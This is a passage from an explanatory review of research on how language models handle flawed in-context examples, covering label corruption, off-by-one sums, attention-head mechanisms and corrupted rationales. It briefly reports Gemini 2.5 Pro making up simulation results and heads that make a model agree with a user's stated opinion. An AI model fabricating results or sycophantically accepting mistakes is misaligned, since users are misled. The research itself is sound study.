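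Reasoning before answering changes these results considerably. Nguyen and colleagues gave six language models a few numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and asked for the next one. The prompt included one sentence about where the distribution's centre was likely to lie. When that sentence was as informative to an ideal predictor as about 35 demonstrations, every model without reasoning got less than a third of that value from it. With reasoning, four of the six, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted almost as accurately as the ideal predictor.

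The researchers then added a warning that the sentence had a 10% chance of being wrong, and made it wrong that often. Its value to the ideal predictor fell to the equivalent of 5 demonstrations, and nearly all of that value came from using the numbers to judge whether the sentence was true. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 gained the same amount from the sentence with reasoning, but only about 1 demonstration's worth without it.

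Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast in a different task. They invented protein classes, gave the models the likelihood of each experimental result for each class, and asked them to update the probability of each class as results came in. The models' answers soon became far from correct without reasoning, but with it they were close to correct whenever an exact calculation was possible. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right approach but made up the simulation's results. It matched the ideal once it could run code.

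The sums for the shipping quotes are much easier than these, so a current reasoning model should have no trouble with the arithmetic, but it is less clear that it will choose the right sum when the prompt leaves something out. In another version of their test, Nguyen and colleagues told the model that the description had a 50% chance of being wrong, but not what would be true in that case. GPT-6 Sol then mostly gave the description a fixed weight, regardless of the numbers. Where this method and the ideal one gave clearly different results, at most 5% of the model's answers were closer to the ideal, compared with at least 92% when the prompt spelled out the alternative.

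A user who suspects a mistake might therefore get better results by writing "if the 2 kg are a mistake, the price is weight times rate" than by writing "these quotes may contain errors". Nobody has tested this on worked examples.

Claude Haiku 5.5 also had trouble when the description was informal, giving the centre as "about" some value, "give or take" some amount. It often just repeated that value, even with reasoning enabled. In one condition, it gave the description a weight of 0.72, when the ideal weight was 0.20.

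### What the calculation leaves out

The shipping calculation started from explicit priors, but real models have none that anyone can look up. Researchers have to infer from a model's answers whether it behaves as if conventions were more likely than mistakes. Those answers also depend on wording and on the order of the examples, and correct but unusual examples can shift them too.

A model may also fail to act on a sensible belief. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights after watching which ones a user picks. One model was trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and agreed with that assistant in 84% of cases. Another was trained on the user's true choices and agreed with it in 69%. Decoding the models' internal states showed that the second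 model held more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

Linear regression also differs greatly from reasoning in words. Nguyen and colleagues used a task closer to ordinary language, in which models sorted messages into two folders by an unknown rule drawn from 60 possibilities. A written note narrowed the rule to two candidates but had a 50% chance of being wrong. After four sorted messages, 87% of GPT-6 Sol's predictions with reasoning were closer to the ideal than to a fixed-weight compromise, compared with 45% without reasoning. The models can therefore check a verbal rule against examples, at least when the prompt lists the possible rules and gives the odds.

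A rationale gives them neither, and only some of its lines may be right. In the theory, a description is either relevant or irrelevant as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a description that is right about only some parts of a task would need a separate probability for each part. The shipping quotes would need one each for the layout, the multiplication and the 2 kg.

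## Experiments that change the answers in the examples, and what happens inside the model

The simplest way to test whether a model follows its examples is to change the answers in them. Most of these experiments use classification, where the answer is a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The examples give no reasons for their labels. If a prompt labels glowing reviews "negative", researchers can check whether the model labels the next glowing review "negative" too.

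### Random labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that wrong labels in a prompt hardly mattered, although they do a lot of damage when developers train a model on them. The researchers tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters, including GPT-3, usually with 16 examples per prompt. In some prompts they replaced every label with one picked at random from the possible answers. Across 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, this lowered the scores of nearly every model by no more than 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

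Even with random labels, examples usually gave much better results than no examples. To find out why, Min and colleagues changed other parts of the prompt. Swapping the example texts for sentences from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four setups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Leaving out either the texts or the labels removed most or all of the benefit. They concluded that examples mainly show a model what the texts look like, which answers are possible and how to lay out a reply, and that the knowledge of which label suits which text comes from training. Wang and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about nonsensical rationales.

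These results already included exceptions. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong, and 14 points on a set of financial news sentences when the labels were random.

Three months later, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that the averages hid large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. They also measured the effect of partly wrong labels by fitting a straight line for each dataset:

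accuracy = *a* + *b* × (percentage of examples with the correct label)

The slope *b* is the model's sensitivity to the labels. Over 17 datasets it averaged about 0.31, so each additional 1% of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. On individual datasets the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8.

Sensitivity was often low because the models had little accuracy to lose. On the datasets where labels made little difference, they mostly did little better than guessing even with correct labels. Some of the high sensitivity came from changing how often each label appeared, rather than from pairing inputs with the wrong labels. If most posts in a dataset are harmless, for example, randomizing the labels makes "hateful" look much more common than it is. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels to remove this effect, GPT-J's sensitivity on those datasets was still 0.31, and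 the larger GPT-NeoX's was 0.19.

They also found that describing the task in more detail made wrong labels less harmful without reducing accuracy, whereas using more examples made them more harmful. By analogy, adding a sentence to the shipping prompt about how the firm sets its prices should make the model depend less on the clerk's two quotes.

### Flipped labels

Random labels are an unsystematic flaw. With two possible labels, about half are right by chance, and the errors follow no rule. A model can do well on such a prompt by relying on what it learned in training. Doing well there doesn't show what it would do with a systematic flaw, such as flipped labels, which mark every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive".

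| Labels in the examples | Rule to copy | Answers from a model that relies on its training | Answers from a model that follows the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The usual one | Right | Right |
| Random | None | Right | No consistent pattern |
| Flipped | The usual one, reversed | Right | Wrong every time |

The same model can therefore be little affected by random labels and still copy flipped ones. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) by flipping a growing share of the labels in two-way classification tasks, with 16 examples of each class. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that is right 90% of the time with correct examples should fall to 10% if it copies the flip perfectly, and guessing would give 50%.

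The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5% when every label in the examples was flipped, so it mostly followed the examples. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models lost some accuracy but often stayed at or above 50%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%, even at 175 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override the usual meaning of a label.

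Instruction training also made a difference. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, and its accuracy never fell below the guessing level. Yet it was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", with the smallest version gaining 9.6 points on that test. The training had made the model better at learning a new rule but less likely to follow one that contradicted what the words mean. It doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions.

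Further training can make models less reluctant to follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training instruction-tuned models on examples whose labels are arbitrary symbols. Before this training, the models matched the flipped labels much less often than random guessing would. Afterwards, they matched them about as often as guessing or slightly more, although none of the training examples had flipped labels. Developers therefore have some control over how readily a model copies an odd answer.

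Later work makes the role of size less clear. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including some with little more than a billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks where the answer depends on a text in the prompt. But Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they could not learn flipped labels at all. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified film reviews with 92.5% accuracy after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. About half its answers in the second case matched the flipped labels, so the examples affected its answers, but it did not follow them consistently.

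Krishna Kumar bases the stronger conclusion on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label. These labels always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are better evidence, and they show that even a few flipped examples had a large effect. On sentiment tasks, one flipped example lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

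Flipped labels are a harsher test of imitation than the shipping quotes, because a model that follows them has to label a glowing review "negative". Adding 2 kg to a parcel doesn't contradict anything the model learned in training, so a model that doesn't follow flipped labels might still add the 2 kg.

### Off-by-one addition

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies a rule that resembles the extra 2 kg more closely. Its prompts contain sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then ask for 3+3. A model that uses ordinary arithmetic answers 6, and one that copies the pattern answers 7. The prompts had up to 32 examples, with numbers up to 999. The answer to the new sum never appeared in the examples, so a model could follow the pattern only by adding the extra 1 itself, not by repeating a number it had seen.

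All six models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to add the extra 1, and did so more reliably with more examples. The two best, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4, almost always gave answers that included it after eight examples.

We would expect this from a system that continues text, because someone who has written 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 will probably write 3+3=7. Five of the six models were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. The prompts also didn't indicate whether the author had added the extra 1 on purpose or by mistake. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn such a rule from answers alone, but not that an assistant would apply it.

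Ye and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. A Transformer splits text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words or digits) and passes them through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Some of what a layer adds comes from its *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the latest token into a score for every possible next token. Gemma-2 9B, the Google model they examined most closely, has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 heads.

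Their method, *path patching*, finds out which heads matter by swapping their outputs between two runs of the model:

1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and on an off-by-one prompt (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), and store what every head produces.
2. Run the off-by-one prompt again, but give one head the output it had in the ordinary run. Let this change reach only one chosen destination, such as the final scores or the input to another head.
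3. Measure how far the model's preference shifts from 7 back towards 6.

The researchers measured preference as the score of the ordinary answer minus the score of the off-by-one answer. In Gemma-2, this averaged 7.17 for ordinary prompts and −1.26 for off-by-one prompts, a difference of 8.43. They kept heads whose replacement closed more than 2% of that difference. Replacing one head in layer 39 closed 27% of it.

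Working backward from the final scores, they found ten heads that affected the answer directly. They then worked backward from the inputs to those heads and found eight more earlier along the path. The 18 heads fall into three groups, listed here in the order information passes through them.

- **Previous-token heads** (eight) operate on the answers in the examples. After "1+1=", the model's earlier layers have already worked out 2, but the next token is 3. These heads look back from the 3 to the equals sign and appear to record the mismatch.
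- **Function-induction heads** (six) operate at the equals sign of the new sum. They look back to the answers in the examples, retrieve the recorded mismatch and add the instruction "+1" to the model's working.
- **Consolidation heads** (four) are in the last layers and seem to combine this with the rest of the calculation to settle the answer.

The name "function induction" comes from *induction heads*, which researchers found earlier. If a text has mentioned "Llama 0" and "Llama" appears again, an induction head copies the earlier token by making "0" more likely to come next. A function-induction head instead carries over an operation, which the model can apply to a number that wasn't in the examples.

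To test whether the six function-induction heads were necessary, Ye and colleagues gave Gemma-2 prompts with 16 examples. The intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When they replaced the six heads' outputs with those the same heads produced for ordinary sums, the model answered 100% of the sums correctly by normal arithmetic. Setting the outputs to zero, or to their average over ordinary sums, also fully restored normal addition. Disabling six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

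They also did the reverse, adding the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones on prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model normally predicts 3. This made it favour 4. The heads added 1 through their combined effect, and no single head supplied the whole rule. One raised the score of the next number, another lowered the score of the original number, and a third raised the scores of all larger digits.

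The account is incomplete. The researchers identified the heads using prompts with only four examples, where the model gave the off-by-one answer just 33% of the time. The 18 heads alone reproduced about 78% of the effect on the model's preference, so other parts of the model must contribute. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral had similar groups of heads, though Mistral's consolidation heads were less distinct.

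### One mechanism for several rules

The six heads in Gemma-2 that help produce wrong sums also help with other unusual tasks. The researchers disabled them in four: adding 2 to each sum, moving the answer to a multiple-choice question one letter along, encoding letters with a Caesar cipher (*c* becomes *e*, *x* becomes *z*), and adding in base 8. The model became much worse at all four and mostly went back to the usual answers. It could still partly do the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other heads must help with those.

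The base-8 results show a limit that matters for the shipping quotes. Some two-digit sums have the same answer in base 8 and base 10, such as 60 + 16 = 76, but others differ. For example, 25 + 16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8. Gemma-2 seemed to add in base 10 and then adjust the result. After 32 examples, it failed to make the right adjustment in more than 80% of the sums that needed one, and it made an unnecessary adjustment in 7% of the others.

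Gemma-2 could learn "always add 1" from examples but struggled with "add 2 under certain conditions". If the firm's rule is to add 2 kg only when goods travel in a crate, a model may learn from the quotes to add the 2 kg always or hardly ever. A larger model might do better.

On the base-8 test, a model can also get answers right with a poor method. Some sums come out the same in both bases, so a model that had learned nothing about base 8 would still get part of the test right.

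### Where false answers take over

Two years before the work on addition, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside models for the cause of copied errors. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples from 14 text-classification datasets. In the main experiment, every label was wrong in a consistent way. For example, a prompt might label all business stories "science" and all science stories "world".

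With 40 consistently mislabeled examples, GPT-J's accuracy was on average 28 points lower than with correct labels. On the same tasks, the loss was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were wrong. GPT-J was also copying the error rather than just becoming less accurate, since on tasks with more than two labels it chose the particular wrong label that the examples called for about twice as often after 40 examples as with none.

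The researchers then used the *logit lens* to see at which layer the error appeared. A model normally converts its list of numbers into scores for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped there.

In the early layers, correct and false examples led to similar accuracy. The two then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call the *critical layer*. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After it, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. They call this "overthinking", though the term doesn't refer to writing a long chain of thought.

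They also removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and measured its accuracy again. The *MLPs* in the table are the parts of each layer that process each token separately.

| Version of GPT-J | Accuracy with correct examples | Accuracy with false examples |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Without the later layers | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Without the attention heads in those layers | 64.5% | 47.6% |
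| Without the MLPs in those layers | 65.8% | 38.0% |

Removing only the later attention heads helped as much as removing the later layers entirely, which suggested that these heads bring in the false answers. The effect was clearest in GPT-J. Removing the later layers raised accuracy with false examples by only about 3 points in GPT2-XL and 1 point in GPT-NeoX. Even with its later layers removed, GPT-J was still 16 points less accurate with false examples than with correct ones.

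Next, the researchers searched for individual heads that copied wrong labels. They used a toy task in which a prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then ask about beet. They define a *false induction head* as one that attends to the earlier labels, concentrates on those that follow items of the same kind (here, other vegetables), and makes those labels more likely as the answer. They scored all of GPT-J's heads for the first two properties and picked the top five, about 1% of the total. These five also had the third property. On average, they raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's, while randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

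Setting the output of these five heads to zero reduced the gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. Since the researchers had chosen the heads using the toy task alone, the same few heads evidently copy labels in many kinds of text. More than half the gap remained, and the researchers suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing a head does some damage itself by putting the model in a state that never occurred in training.

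In a further test, they labelled film reviews "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative", and stopping early gave results no better than guessing. This suggests that the middle layers held the right answer only where the model had already learned what the labels meant, so the experiments don't show that the model generally computes the truth in its middle layers and then suppresses it. For the new parcel, stopping early would at best recover the answer that the model would give without the quotes, which is 30 euros whether or not the firm charges for packaging.

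### Deleting the heads as a remedy

The work on addition gives developers reasons not to remove the five heads permanently, even if those heads cause a large part of the copying.

Ye and colleagues point out that both experiments use a two-step task. The model first does something familiar, such as recognizing a business story or adding two numbers, and then applies a change it picked up from the examples, such as swapping the label or adding 1. In both experiments, the familiar step happens earlier in the model than the change. The main difference is that the model can copy a swapped label from the prompt but has to work out the off-by-one answer.

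Nobody has shown that the two papers describe the same heads. One team studied GPT-J, the other studied Gemma-2 and three other newer models, and they used different methods to choose heads. But within Gemma-2, the same six heads help produce both the false answer 1+1=3 and a correctly encoded cipher, which a user might well want. Ye and colleagues therefore warn that zeroing such heads to make a model more truthful could also remove useful abilities.

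Halawi and colleagues checked for side effects by measuring accuracy with correct examples, but they used tasks such as judging sentiment, where the model can rely on its training. A model that had lost all ability to learn a new convention might still pass. Detecting that loss would require tasks where the examples are the only source of the rule, such as a house style or a packaging allowance. In the shipping case, a model without these heads would tend to ignore the extra 2 kg even for a firm that charges for packaging.

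The prompts in both experiments never indicated whether the odd answers were conventions or mistakes, so neither experiment shows that models are unable to tell the two apart. Adding a sentence such as "our totals always include 1 extra" might change how strongly the heads act, or it might work through other parts of the model. Either result would reveal more about why a model copies or ignores the odd answers than deleting heads can.

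Deletion may also miss errors that reach the model by another route. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the heads that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agree with an opinion the user has stated. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified as induction heads, and none of the ten most important opinion heads was among them. Removing the heads that copy labels would therefore probably not stop this model from accepting a mistake that a user asserts. The comparison covers only heads that copy tokens, so it does not show whether the opinion heads resemble the function-induction heads in Gemma-2, as Ye and colleagues had speculated.

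Detection may be a more promising use of these findings. If a model's middle layers favour 30 and its final answer is 36, the examples have probably changed the result. The developer could use this mismatch as a cue for the model to mention the extra 2 kg. Halawi and colleagues report that later researchers built on their work to detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model reads. A developer who used the mismatch as a cue would still need a way to ignore harmless differences, since a good example also changes the answer.

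### Newer models

Little work repeats these experiments on current models. The closest is *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which tested six base models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had eight examples, all with the same label, such as "cat". The model had to classify a description of a dog ("barks, fetches sticks"). Accuracy was 12% or less in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples had equal numbers of each label. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

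The models also followed the examples when the labels were nonsense. When the labels in the prompt were a mixture of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", the models gave those five words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account of in-context learning, though it is also reasonable to expect another nonsense answer after seeing eight in a row.

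Liu found a pattern in Llama-3.2-1B like the one in GPT-J. The logit lens gave the right answer almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but never by layer 14. Later layers seem to override the correct answer. However, final accuracy was also low (49%) with balanced labels, so this small model's later layers spoiled many answers even when the examples were fair.

In Pythia-1B, giving just four heads the outputs they had with correctly labelled examples undid 88% of the effect. But zeroing the heads that most strongly promoted the wrong label worked less well than it had in GPT-J. It didn't reduce the errors, and it lowered accuracy with balanced examples. Liu concludes that these heads promote labels in general, right or wrong.

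Prompt format also mattered. Instruction-tuned models made the same mistake when they received the examples as plain text, and their accuracy was 52 to 87 points lower than with balanced labels. The standard chat format cut this gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families. Results from base models may therefore overstate how much an assistant would copy in ordinary use.

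In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) studied how examples affect the internal state of more recent models, mainly from the Qwen3 family. They used only correct examples. A model had to infer a hidden grid from a list of moves between neighbouring points, then say which point lay two steps to the right of another. Worked examples from other grids improved its answers, but the researchers could read the grid's layout from the model's internal state equally well with and without them. The examples had changed how much the model used the layout, which fits the idea that demonstrations often affect how a model uses knowledge it already has.

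None of the experiments with false answers described here used a reasoning model. They mostly measured the first word or number after "Label:" or "=", before a model could write out any reasoning. A reasoning model could write that 1+1 is 2, note that the examples conflict with this, and infer what the user wants before it answers. It might still answer 7, but that answer would no longer depend on a single pass through the layers, and the percentages for GPT-J and Gemma-2 are a poor guide to how often it would give it.

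## Experiments that corrupt the reasoning in the examples

Examples that include reasoning give a model more to imitate than examples with only an answer. The model can copy arithmetic errors, jumbled steps or irrelevant statements, or it can ignore the reasoning and work from the question. To find out which happens, researchers have corrupted the reasoning in the examples, usually keeping the answers correct, and counted how many new problems the model solves.

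### Nonsense that ends in the right answer

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Wang and colleagues, who wrote the nonsensical rationale about Leah's chocolates. They gave eight demonstrations to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, and tested it on 800 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. In one demonstration, the question is how much money Olivia has left from 23 dollars after buying five bagels at 3 dollars each.

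- **Valid rationale:** she spent 5 × 3 = 15 dollars, so she has 23 − 15 = 8 left.
- **Invalid rationale:** she earned 23 − 5 = 18 dollars, and 18 / 3 = 6, so she has 6 + 2 = 8 left.

The invalid version treats a purchase as earnings and adds an unexplained 2. The other seven contain different errors. One multiplies 3 parked cars by 2 new arrivals and then subtracts 1, and another divides by a number of workers that isn't in the question. All but one still reach the right answer (the exception leaves a golfer with 37 balls instead of 33).

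In another prompt, Wang and colleagues shuffled the numbers and phrases of the valid rationales, so that steps came before the facts they depended on. In a further prompt, they replaced the numbers and phrases with material from elsewhere, so that the question about Leah's chocolates came with working about the length of Patricia's hair. They also ran the prompts on three more models of the same period.

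| Model | Answers only | Valid rationales | Invalid | Out of order | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4% | 48.5% | 39.5% | 23.1% | 11.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 31.0% | 16.2% |
| PaLM | 15.0% | 37.0% | 31.8% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Flan-PaLM | 21.8% | 63.8% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

The paper's main claim is that invalid rationales preserve "over 80-90%" of the performance of valid ones. For text-davinci-002's answers, the figure is 81% (39.5 / 48.5), but that includes problems the model could solve without any rationale. Valid rationales raised its accuracy by 33.1 points and invalid ones raised it by 24.1, which is 73% of the benefit.

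The two prompts gave different outcomes on 196 of the 800 problems. The model solved 134 of these only with valid rationales and 62 only with invalid ones. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times, so valid reasoning clearly helped this model, although much less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues instead stress the 62 problems and conclude that a systematic difference between the prompts is unlikely.

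The exact size of the loss is less certain, because it rests on one set of eight nonsensical rationales. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) kept the questions and answers in PaLM's prompts fixed and changed only the rationales. Accuracy varied widely on several language tasks, and on three of the four, it was lower with rationales written by people than with none. A different set of nonsensical rationales might therefore lower accuracy by more or less than 9 points. The GSM8K experiment also did not include a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning without any demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much the nonsense added to such a request.

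The models' reasoning is more informative than their scores. After invalid demonstrations, text-davinci-002 usually reasoned soundly, and when it went wrong it made the same types of mistake as it did after valid ones. After irrelevant rationales, 15 of the 20 answers that the researchers read contained reasoning about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses. When the researchers shuffled only the phrases in the examples, 14 of 20 answers were also out of order. So the model ignored bad arithmetic in its examples but copied a change of subject and a jumbled order.

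The 11.0% accuracy with irrelevant rationales overstates the harm from bad reasoning alone, because those demonstrations also have wrong answers. For example, the correct answer to the question about Leah and her sister's chocolates is 39, but the rationale paired with it is about Patricia's hair and ends in 21. When only the wording came from another problem, and the numbers and answer still fitted the question, accuracy was 32.8%.

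These corruptions did not affect Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on arithmetic problems with written reasoning. It solved about 64% of the test problems whatever the rationales in the prompt contained, which suggests that it was learning almost nothing from them.

### Harder tasks

Critics objected that grade-school problems were too few and too easy to support a general conclusion. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier language models had scored below the average human rater. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, with three demonstrations per task.

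Each invalid rationale was written by hand and paired with the correct answer. In a task about logical expressions, one rationale claims that English does not permit multiple negatives, so "not not True" means "not True". In a task about dates, another reasons that if tomorrow is 12 November 2019, then today is 12 November 2018. Averaged over the tasks, prompts with valid rationales did best, those with invalid rationales came close behind, and those with only answers did worst. The order varied by task, and the invalid prompt sometimes did best.

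The result extends the earlier finding to more kinds of problem but not to more models, since the researchers could afford to test only one. They report the averages in a graph, without exact figures. Some of their invalid rationales still contain useful guidance. The one about double negatives correctly states at the start that brackets come first and that "not" takes priority over "and" and "or", so a model could learn the method from the opening lines and ignore the rest.

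While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the published originals for at least three of the tasks, which the original authors confirmed. One error is −61 × −3 = 123, where the first number should have been −41. Another is only a misspelt name. Even carefully written demonstrations in a standard benchmark can therefore contain steps that a model cannot justify, and nobody had noticed these errors because the answers were right.

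### Wrong steps in an unfamiliar method

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found much more harm. Their benchmark, NoRa (short for "noisy rationales"), has 26,391 questions in five groups: addition in base 9, addition in base 11, two tasks that translate commands into sequences of actions, and one about family relations. They inserted irrelevant steps, like the list of oceans, and inaccurate ones, such as 5 + 5 = 10 in base 9.

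The researchers also varied the amount of noise, adding two, four or six bad steps to the eight in a clean rationale for base-9 addition. The results below are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with three demonstrations, and each range runs from the least noise to the most.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 39.3% to 26.6% | 23.2% to 6.0% |
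| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 19.1% to 10.7% | 14.0% to 3.6% |
| Commands, same length | 8.8% | 32.7% | 28.1% to 23.0% | 29.1% to 22.7% |
| Commands, longer | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.3% to 6.0% | 7.0% to 6.0% |
| Family relations | 40.0% | 45.7% | 44.3% to 41.4% | 36.7% to 28.3% |

With six inaccurate steps per rationale, GPT-3.5 lost seven-eighths of its accuracy in base 9 and did slightly worse than with no demonstrations. At the middle noise level, inaccurate steps also lowered the accuracy of other models of that generation. Google's Gemini Pro fell from 88.0% to 21.2% in base 9, and the open model Mixtral lost up to 23.8 points. Llama 2 lost no more than 2.2 points, but it solved only 4.9% of the base-9 sums even with clean rationales.

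Adding demonstrations helped when the noise was light but not when it was heavy. In base 9, going from one demonstration to three raised accuracy from 17.5% to 23.2% when each had two inaccurate steps. When each had six, the same increase lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 6.0%.

Zhou and colleagues also moved clean rationales to the wrong questions, so that the working for one sum appeared under another. Accuracy in base 9 fell only to 34.5%, a smaller drop than we would expect if the model needed each rationale to match its question. Accuracy was lower when the rationales were under the right questions but contained two inaccurate steps. This is probably because a misplaced rationale still shows how to carry a digit in base 9, whereas a stray sum in the middle of the procedure makes the method harder to see.

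### Why the studies disagree

How much corrupted reasoning hurts a model seems to depend partly on what the model could already do. Text-davinci-002 had seen a lot of ordinary arithmetic in training, so it could replace Olivia's imaginary earnings with a sensible subtraction. GPT-3.5 could solve only 7.2% of the base-9 sums on its own, so almost all of its success with clean demonstrations depended on them, and it could do little when they were wrong. The comparison between PaLM and Flan-PaLM is consistent with this, since Flan-PaLM had extra training on arithmetic with written reasoning and was completely unaffected by bad rationales.

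The flaws also differ. The bagel rationale is nonsense from its first calculation, so nobody could follow it as a method. In NoRa, the bad steps appear in an otherwise correct procedure, and to follow that procedure a model has to work out which lines belong to it. The remark that 5 + 9 = 14 looks much like the lines around it, because base-9 addition legitimately uses base-10 sums as intermediate steps.

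The method of selecting each word explains little of the difference between the two studies' results. Wang and colleagues always used the model's most likely next word, while Zhou and colleagues allowed some randomness. When Zhou and colleagues removed the randomness, accuracy in base 9 rose to 61.0% with clean rationales but was only 29.7% with light inaccurate noise and 5.0% with heavy noise.

The studies also measure different things. NoRa scores only final answers, so GPT-3.5's 6.0% in base 9 doesn't show whether it copied the stray sums into its working or failed to learn the method. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of correct intermediate numbers that appeared in the working. For text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, that share was 43.9% after valid rationales and 39.8% after invalid ones, a smaller gap than in the final answers.

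### Does the flaw form a rule?

One way to reconcile the studies is to suppose that models copy flaws that follow a rule, but fall back on what they already know when the flaws in a prompt have nothing in common. None of these experiments was designed to test this interpretation. If it is right, and if the extra 2 kg in the shipping quotes is a flaw, it is the kind that models copy, because both quotes contain it and both totals include it.

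The main GSM8K result fits well. The eight nonsensical rationales share no error, and the model went back to ordinary arithmetic. The irrelevant rationales also fit. Each is about a different subject, but none addresses the question, and text-davinci-002 followed the rule "write about something else" in 15 of 20 answers. Off-by-one addition, where every sum is 1 too high, is the clearest case of a copied rule, although its prompts contain no reasoning.

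Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report newer and more awkward results in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and increased the number of flawed demonstrations to 40. Some prompts paired sound rationales with false answers, and others paired false rationales with correct answers.

| Task | False answers | False rationales |
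|---|---|---|
| Is the coin still heads up? | Yes and no reversed | "Flipped" becomes "not flipped" |
| GSM8K | A random number | Plus and minus swapped, times and divide swapped |
| Working out a date | A random date | Every date moved by 30 days |

With four or five demonstrations, neither kind of flaw made much difference on any task. With more, reversed answers to the coin question caused the steepest drop in accuracy because the models learned to reverse their own answers, as the reading predicts. The swapped operators in GSM8K also follow a fixed rule, and with 40 demonstrations they cut accuracy by half. A small number of demonstrations was therefore not enough to make these models copy a rule that contradicts ordinary arithmetic. The shipping quotes contradict nothing a model has learned about prices, so fewer of them might be enough for it to copy their pattern.

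Two results do not fit this reading. Random answers in GSM8K form no rule, yet 40 of them lowered accuracy by nearly half, about as much as the swapped operators did. One could argue that random answers teach a rule, that an answer need not follow from its working, but if any collection of errors can count as a rule after the fact, the reading predicts very little. The reworded coin rationales change the same words in the same way every time, yet accuracy stayed about level however many the prompt contained. This test may be flawed, since a model could copy "not flipped" into its working and still give the correct answer, as the demonstrations do.

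NoRa is hard to classify because its stray facts about oceans and genetics have nothing in common, while its inaccurate sums in base 9 resemble one another enough that a model might pick up a habit of inserting them. The collapse in base 9 is consistent with the model falling back on prior knowledge, since it had hardly any. That explanation doesn't fit the results on family relations. GPT-3.5 answered 40.0% of those questions correctly with no demonstrations and 28.3% with heavily flawed ones, so the flaws interfered with something the model could already do.

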